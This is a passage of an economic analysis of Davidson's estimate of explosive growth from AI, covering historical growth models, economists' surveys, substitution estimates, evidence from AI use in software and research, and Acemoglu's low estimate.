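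The ignorance story, in which growth explodes for some unknown reason, contributes only about one percentage point to his total, even though it is one of his three arguments for taking explosive growth seriously. He said that 5% or 10% would also be reasonable in place of his 2%, which would raise the contribution to roughly three to five points.

### What history alone would predict

As a check, Davidson looked at what the GWP record implies if one simply extends it. Roodman had already fitted a model to the data in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

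g = s · Y^B

Here g is the growth rate of GWP, Y is GWP, and s and B are constants estimated from the data. The full model also has a small depreciation term and random shocks. If B is above 0, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of GWP multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The model gives even odds of explosive growth by 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

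Those dates are too early because the model overestimates current growth. Its median prediction for 2020 was about 7%, while the economy was growing at about 3%. The model assumes that each shock is independent of the last, so it attributes fifty years of below-trend growth to chance and predicts an immediate return to the old trend. This assumption also makes the range too narrow, because the model underestimates the chance of several slow decades in a row.

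Davidson built a variant that starts from actual recent growth. It works as follows:

1. Divide history into periods in which GWP rose by the same factor. He preferred a factor of 1.6, but doublings are easier to follow.
2. For each period, calculate how much faster or slower the economy grew than in the period before. Growth in 2000–2019, for example, was 1.19 times growth in 1977–2000.
3. Pick one of these past ratios at random and apply it to the latest growth rate. If growth was 4% and the ratio is 1.25, growth in the next period is 5%, and GWP takes about 14 years to double.
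4. Repeat from the new growth rate, and record when growth passes 30%.

This procedure gives a median year of 2082 for explosive growth (a later table in the report has 2084), about 40 years after Roodman's. The 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870. Davidson's preferred version also makes old data less likely to be picked, so that growth in 1820 counts about half as much as growth in 2000, and growth in 3000 BCE about a quarter as much. That version moves the median to 2093, with a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens.

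The median year of explosive growth depends a good deal on how far back the data go. The table shows the median for different starting points, and the variant discounts older data.

| First year of data | Roodman's model | Davidson's variant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

Both medians fall before 2100 only if the data start well before 1600, and those early figures are the ones that historians trust least. (Davidson warns that Roodman's model fits the shorter series badly, so its dates in the last three rows could easily be off by decades.)

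The variant also measures changes in growth as ratios, so Benjamin Jones's objection to ratios applies here too. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that explosive growth would come much later if the variant instead added past changes in percentage points. He justifies using ratios on the grounds that Roodman's model implies them. That is reasonable for an adjustment to Roodman's model, but it means the variant isn't independent support for that model.

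Neither model includes the demographic transition or AI. Davidson suggested that if AI won't affect growth for another thirty years, the 2082 median should be thirty years later, at about 2110. He was inclined to trust a projection somewhere between the two models if people develop AI that can replace workers, and the standard story if they don't. The exercise therefore does little to support his 30%, but it does counter the view that the historical record makes explosive growth this century absurd.

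### What economists expected

Economists' projections of output to 2100 differ widely, partly because they set up the problem differently. One family of statistical models assumes that growth in each period equals a fixed long-run average plus a temporary deviation, so growth can be high for a while but always returns to the average. Davidson points out that such a model would produce a constant long-run rate even if the data clearly showed growth speeding up. Its tiny probability of explosive growth therefore comes from this assumption and isn't evidence that explosive growth is unlikely.

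A survey is more informative, because experts can consider things that a formal model leaves out. The best one Davidson found was published in 2018 by Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus. They asked other economists to nominate experts, then asked each expert for a range of estimates of average growth in world output per person to 2100. The combined forecast had a mean of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points, which puts the middle 80% of the distribution between about 0.6% and 3.5%. Every expert was at least 90% confident that growth would average less than 5% or 6% (Davidson gives both figures in different places).

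The experts were estimating average growth over the whole period, while explosive growth need last only a decade. If growth stays at 2% until 2090 and is then 30% for ten years, the average from 2018 to 2100 is only about 5%, so an expert who expected this could have given an unremarkable-looking answer. A bell curve with the survey's mean and spread puts the probability of an average that high at less than 1%, so the survey still conflicts with Davidson's estimate. Comparing the survey directly with 30% growth greatly exaggerates the conflict, since 30% is about 25 standard deviations above the mean, which is virtually impossible on the same curve.

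Davidson had several reasons for discounting the survey:

- The experts didn't consider themselves specialists in such long-range forecasts. They rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it.
- The survey showed them growth rates for 1900–2000 but nothing about the earlier acceleration, and it didn't mention AI.
- It never asked about outcomes that they thought less than 10% likely. Strictly speaking, an expert could have believed in a 9% chance of explosive growth without it showing up, though Davidson doubted that any did.
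- People's ranges for very uncertain quantities are usually too narrow, even after a warning about overconfidence, which these experts received.

The second reason seems the most important. Economists who haven't been asked to consider machines doing all the work will probably forecast growth without them, and Davidson's own forecast for that case was no higher than theirs. The survey is therefore poor evidence about his second step, how fast growth would be with such machines, and somewhat better evidence that economists in 2018 didn't expect the machines. Even so, the weaknesses of a survey that implies a probability below 1% are not reasons to believe 30%. Davidson called the experts' view the standard story's most compelling evidence against explosive growth, and he listed why they rule it out as a subject for further research.

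### How reviewers and readers responded

Open Philanthropy asked economists and other researchers to review drafts, and published the reviews of those who agreed. The clearest verdict on the probability was Benjamin Jones's "very unlikely". If we keep Davidson's 45% chance of AI arriving in time, the total probability falls below the 10% floor when the chance of such AI causing explosive growth is less than about 20%. "Very unlikely" would normally mean less than that, so Jones's verdict seems to reject the floor as well.

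In his review, Korinek raised the possibility that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy it trades with never does. Whether this would count as explosive growth depends on how much of the virtual economy's output statisticians include in GWP. Davidson called the idea intriguing but didn't adjust his estimate for it.

Most of the other early readers came from the community concerned with risks from AI. Some thought Davidson was more sceptical than his colleagues. Others questioned whether output was the right thing to forecast, since an AI system could become dangerous while its contribution to the economy was still small. This objection doesn't change the probability of explosive growth, but it means that a low probability wouldn't imply a low chance of catastrophe.

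One reader had tested Kremer's theory of population and ideas in a master's thesis, using radiocarbon dates instead of the rough population estimates Kremer used. Population seemed to have grown in a few jumps separated by long stagnation, with no clear link between a larger population and faster growth. The reader admitted that the thesis was rushed, so its result is tentative. If the result holds up, it weakens the historical case for explosive growth, and therefore Davidson's reasons for putting 80% on theories in which ideas drive growth.

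### Newer forecasts of AI

The AI forecasts in Davidson's first step date from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use. Later forecasts from the same sources predicted earlier dates. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Katja Grace, who led the 2017 survey, repeated it with colleagues in 2023 and received answers from 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, if nothing seriously disrupted science, compared with 2061 in the original survey.

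The wording of the question still greatly affects the answer. When Grace and colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all of them by 2116. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Someone who trusts the answer about occupations more would put the chance of full automation by 2080 below 50%, roughly where Davidson started. Someone who relies on Cotra's dates or the answer about tasks would put it much higher.

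The table shows what this does to the result. It leaves out the small chance of explosive growth without AI.

| Chance that such AI causes explosive growth | 45% chance of AI by 2080 | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| One third | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| 60% (Davidson) | 27% | 42% | 54% |

Davidson puts the probability of the second step, from virtual workers to explosive growth, at 60%. Even certainty that virtual workers will exist by 2080 would therefore raise his overall estimate only to 60%, roughly doubling it. For someone who puts the second step at 10%, no forecast of AI progress would bring the total much above Davidson's lower bound. Because AI has progressed faster, the disagreement now depends more on the second step and less on the first.

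The two steps aren't entirely separate, though. The second is about whether explosive growth begins by 2100, and there is more time for that if AI arrives earlier. Suppose it takes 40 years to get from virtual workers to 30% growth, because robots are slow to improve, power stations take years to build and governments cause delays. Explosive growth would then begin around 2080 if virtual workers arrived in 2040, but not until about 2115 if they arrived in 2075. Earlier AI therefore weakens the objections based on delay, and someone who holds them should also raise the probability they give the second step a little. It doesn't weaken the objection that some essential tasks will always need a person.

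## How well does AI substitute for labour so far?

Nordhaus's model predicts that if machines were about to replace workers on a large scale, the change should show up in productivity, incomes and what firms buy. In the working-paper version of his study, Nordhaus ran seven tests of these predictions on US data up to about 2014.

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of approaching acceleration | What US data showed |
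|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Shifted slightly away from them |
| σ between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s, and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Rose by about half a percentage point a year after 2000 |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rising ever faster | Fell slowly from 1960 |
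| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rose, though computer equipment's share had recently fallen |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Rising | No broad rise |

The last test deals with the objection that official statistics miss much of the progress in computing. If they did, the missing progress should appear as unexplained productivity growth in the industries that use computers, but Nordhaus didn't find any.

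Five of the seven tests failed to show an approaching acceleration, although Nordhaus called the result for σ ambiguous rather than negative. The other two were positive but implied a distant date. If the trend since 2000 continues, capital's share of income will reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years (his summary table gives 100 years away, which is somewhat later). His simulated economy has its singularity at that share. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of the capital stock. He also warned that part of the rise in capital's share might come from housing or measurement error.

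These dates assume that σ stays constant. Suppose capital's share is 40% and effective capital grows 15% a year faster than labour. Under the standard formula, the share then rises by about 0.7 percentage points a year if σ is 1.25, but by about 2.9 points if σ is 5. A new kind of machine that raises σ could therefore make the old trend useless as a forecast, and the change would appear in income statistics only after firms had installed many of them.

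More recent figures don't show such a change yet. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but Jones and Tonetti's figures show computers taking a smaller share of US income than in 2000, because falling prices have more than offset the growth in quantity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

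### Why old estimates of σ say little about AI

Estimates of σ between capital and labour range from about 0.3 to 1.25. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), Gechert, Havranek and colleagues found that published estimates average 0.9, but that the average falls to 0.3 after correcting for selective publication and for choices of data and method that raise the figure. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Karabarbounis and Neiman compared countries and estimated σ at about 1.25. Gechert and colleagues found that such comparisons inflate estimates, so a value below 1 looks more likely.

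Nordhaus reported a σ above 1 for information capital alone, but possibly below 1 for its equipment component since 2000. This is the closest of these estimates to AI, but it covers databases and office computers rather than AI itself.

All these estimates come from firms' past choices among the machines on sale at the time. An accounting firm facing higher wages in 1980 could buy more calculators, but not a machine that did an accountant's whole job. An estimate from that period measures how well calculators replaced accountants' time.

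Hanson's robot economy shows how misleading such an estimate can be. Until robots are worth building, the simplified version of his model is an ordinary Cobb–Douglas economy, so an economist in it would correctly estimate σ at 1. But that estimate would not help them predict the coming jump in growth from 0.9% to 18% a year.

Nordhaus makes a related point with aircraft. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one pilot to none takes labour out of the calculation altogether. Most machines so far have made workers more productive without removing the need for them. The old estimates are still a sensible guide if AI remains one more tool, but they don't show whether it will. For that we need evidence about the work AI does now.

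### Software: more code, less checking

Software is a useful test case because AI is already in heavy use there and companies record every step of the work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a batch of code changes submitted for checking before it becomes part of the product. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so the results are probably closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

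Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues found a 46% gain when they compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two stricter methods put the gain at only about 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically reliable. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice, which is plausible, but the true size of the effect is still quite uncertain.

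Developers don't seem to have inflated the gain by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Nobody measured the value of the added code.

Checking the code became the bottleneck. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The company got round this mostly by letting software do the checking:

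| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Checked by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Checked by an AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. So each reviewer did about as much careful checking as before, and the firm shipped more code by checking each change less.

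This fits Davidson's argument that firms can reorganise work to avoid a scarce human input. Whether it was a good idea depends on which problems the human checks were catching. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but that measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

Two other results suggest limits to substitution. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. Older code may need knowledge that only long-serving staff have, but it also uses older technology, which could explain the difference instead. Monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool by then, rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.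 The extra spending didn't raise output in proportion, although even at $856 a month the tool is cheap compared with an engineer.

He and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI made developers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks, and another in which it made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. The experiment that found a slowdown used tools from early 2025, before the improvements that He and colleagues' data cover.

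Faster coding also leads to a smaller gain in finished software. In September 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Suppose writing code is a fixed share of the work behind a release, and the other steps take as long as before. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, coding must have been about 36% of the work, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

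The 180% is the top of a range, and activity isn't the same as speed, so the 36% is only an illustration. Releases might also have become bigger, or the extra code might not have reached customers yet. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI already replaces software developers rather than typing code for them.

### Research: good engineering, poor judgement

To speed up growth through new ideas, AI has to do research as well as write code. Most tests give an AI system a numerical target, such as training a small model faster, and AI agents have beaten experts at several of these. Open-ended research is harder to test because somebody has to judge whether the result is good.

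In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model and separate funds for computing experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

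The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans only made one fix to the software the agents ran on and helped with some logistics. Almost all of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

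The failures had little to do with technical skill. Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors', but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

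Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent because they ran out of good ideas for using it. Cheaper computing or more of the same machine input would therefore probably have added little. In the growth models' terms, engineering and judgement look like gross complements in this kind of work, and AI has made only engineering abundant.

Two papers are limited evidence for this conclusion. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw much the same failures, so the failures weren't simply due to the choice of model. They concede that nobody knows how much of AI development needs such open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving scores on well-defined measures, agents could contribute a great deal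 without better judgement.

The automated reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human ones, which also hints at how developers might solve the judgement problem. If AI can reliably recognise bad research, they could use its verdicts to train better agents. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the automated reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### What the AI companies report

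AI companies publish their own measures of how far they have automated research. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. But it found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI.

These two findings are compatible, even if the 26% figure is accurate. Suppose σ between research tasks is 0.5 and AI does 26% of them at no cost. Research output then rises 1.35-fold if labour on each remaining task stays the same, and 1.8-fold if researchers can move freely to the remaining tasks. Both are less than a doubling, and they overstate the gain because supervised work isn't free. The speed of discovery rises by even less if researchers duplicate each other's efforts.

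Cunningham and colleagues collect other figures from inside the industry, which vary widely depending on what is measured. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. The effect seems to be smaller for measures closer to finished research, as one would expect if some steps are holding up the rest.

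The effect is growing, however. In one Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did better 64% of the time. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This measures use rather than results, but a company short of computing power presumably wouldn't divert so much of it to something useless.

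### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI already speeds up AI research enough to keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. Their calculation follows a 1% improvement in algorithms once around the loop:

1. Better algorithms make AI more capable. Judging by past models, a 1% improvement adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many AI tests.
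2. More capable AI adds to research effort, by an amount that nobody has measured properly.
3. More research effort improves algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more effort eventually brings a 1% improvement.

Progress keeps accelerating if a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of more than 1%. Since the first 1% adds only 0.065 points, each full point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065).

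To estimate the missing number, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and use Anthropic's fourfold gain for the end. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold gain over the same 16 points.

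The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because staff were rating their own productivity and engineers' time is only one of the inputs to research. But step 3's assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year could be too low. Estimates go up to tenfold, which would roughly double the result. The table shows how much this matters. Its figures follow from the paper's formula but are not in the paper, and they assume that research inputs still triple each year.

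| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Result of a 1% improvement if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | If they improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14% | 0.29% |
| 2-fold | 0.28% | 0.59% |
| 4-fold | 0.56% | 1.18% |

Only the combination of the two highest figures exceeds 1%. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is currently too weak to sustain acceleration is therefore a reasonable but uncertain best guess.

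It is also an average over more than a year in which AI tools went from barely useful to heavily used. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to capability to keep rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

However, the calculation assumes that better algorithms remain useful without more computing power. Much past progress in algorithms helped mainly in very large training runs. In an extreme case the paper works through, better algorithms eventually stop helping at all unless training runs also get bigger.

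### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) contains the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on the economy. He calculated that AI would raise US TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year, which is too little to notice in the statistics.

Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI makes cheaper by the average saving on each. He took about 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments with AI writing and customer-support tools suggested labour savings of 27%. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

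Newer evidence on speed would not change this result much. The 1.46-fold gain found by He and colleagues means about 32% less labour per pull request, close to Acemoglu's 27%. If workers instead became four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff claim to be, and firms automated every exposed task, the same arithmetic would give a TFP gain of about 8% over ten years, or 0.8% a year. This would be a big improvement on recent productivity growth, but nowhere near explosive.

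Executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite were also more optimistic than Acemoglu. They expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over three years, which is also far from explosive growth.

Acemoglu's estimate differs from the explosive case because he assumes that AI lowers the cost of a limited set of tasks once, while people go on doing everything else. Models that predict explosive growth assume that machines can do nearly all tasks, so investing in machines expands the workforce. They also assume that machines can make discoveries, whereas Acemoglu thought large effects on science unlikely within ten years and left them out. His method works for small changes in costs and was not meant for an economy in which labour is no longer scarce.

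So far the evidence is closer to Acemoglu's assumption than to the one behind the case for explosive growth. AI has become very good at some steps of software and research work, but people still do the steps around them. However, his figure of 4.6% of tasks is a forecast of adoption based on the AI of 2023, and it is the part of his estimate that better AI would change first. Someone who expects AI to learn the remaining steps within a decade could therefore accept his calculation but reject this figure and the result that follows from it.
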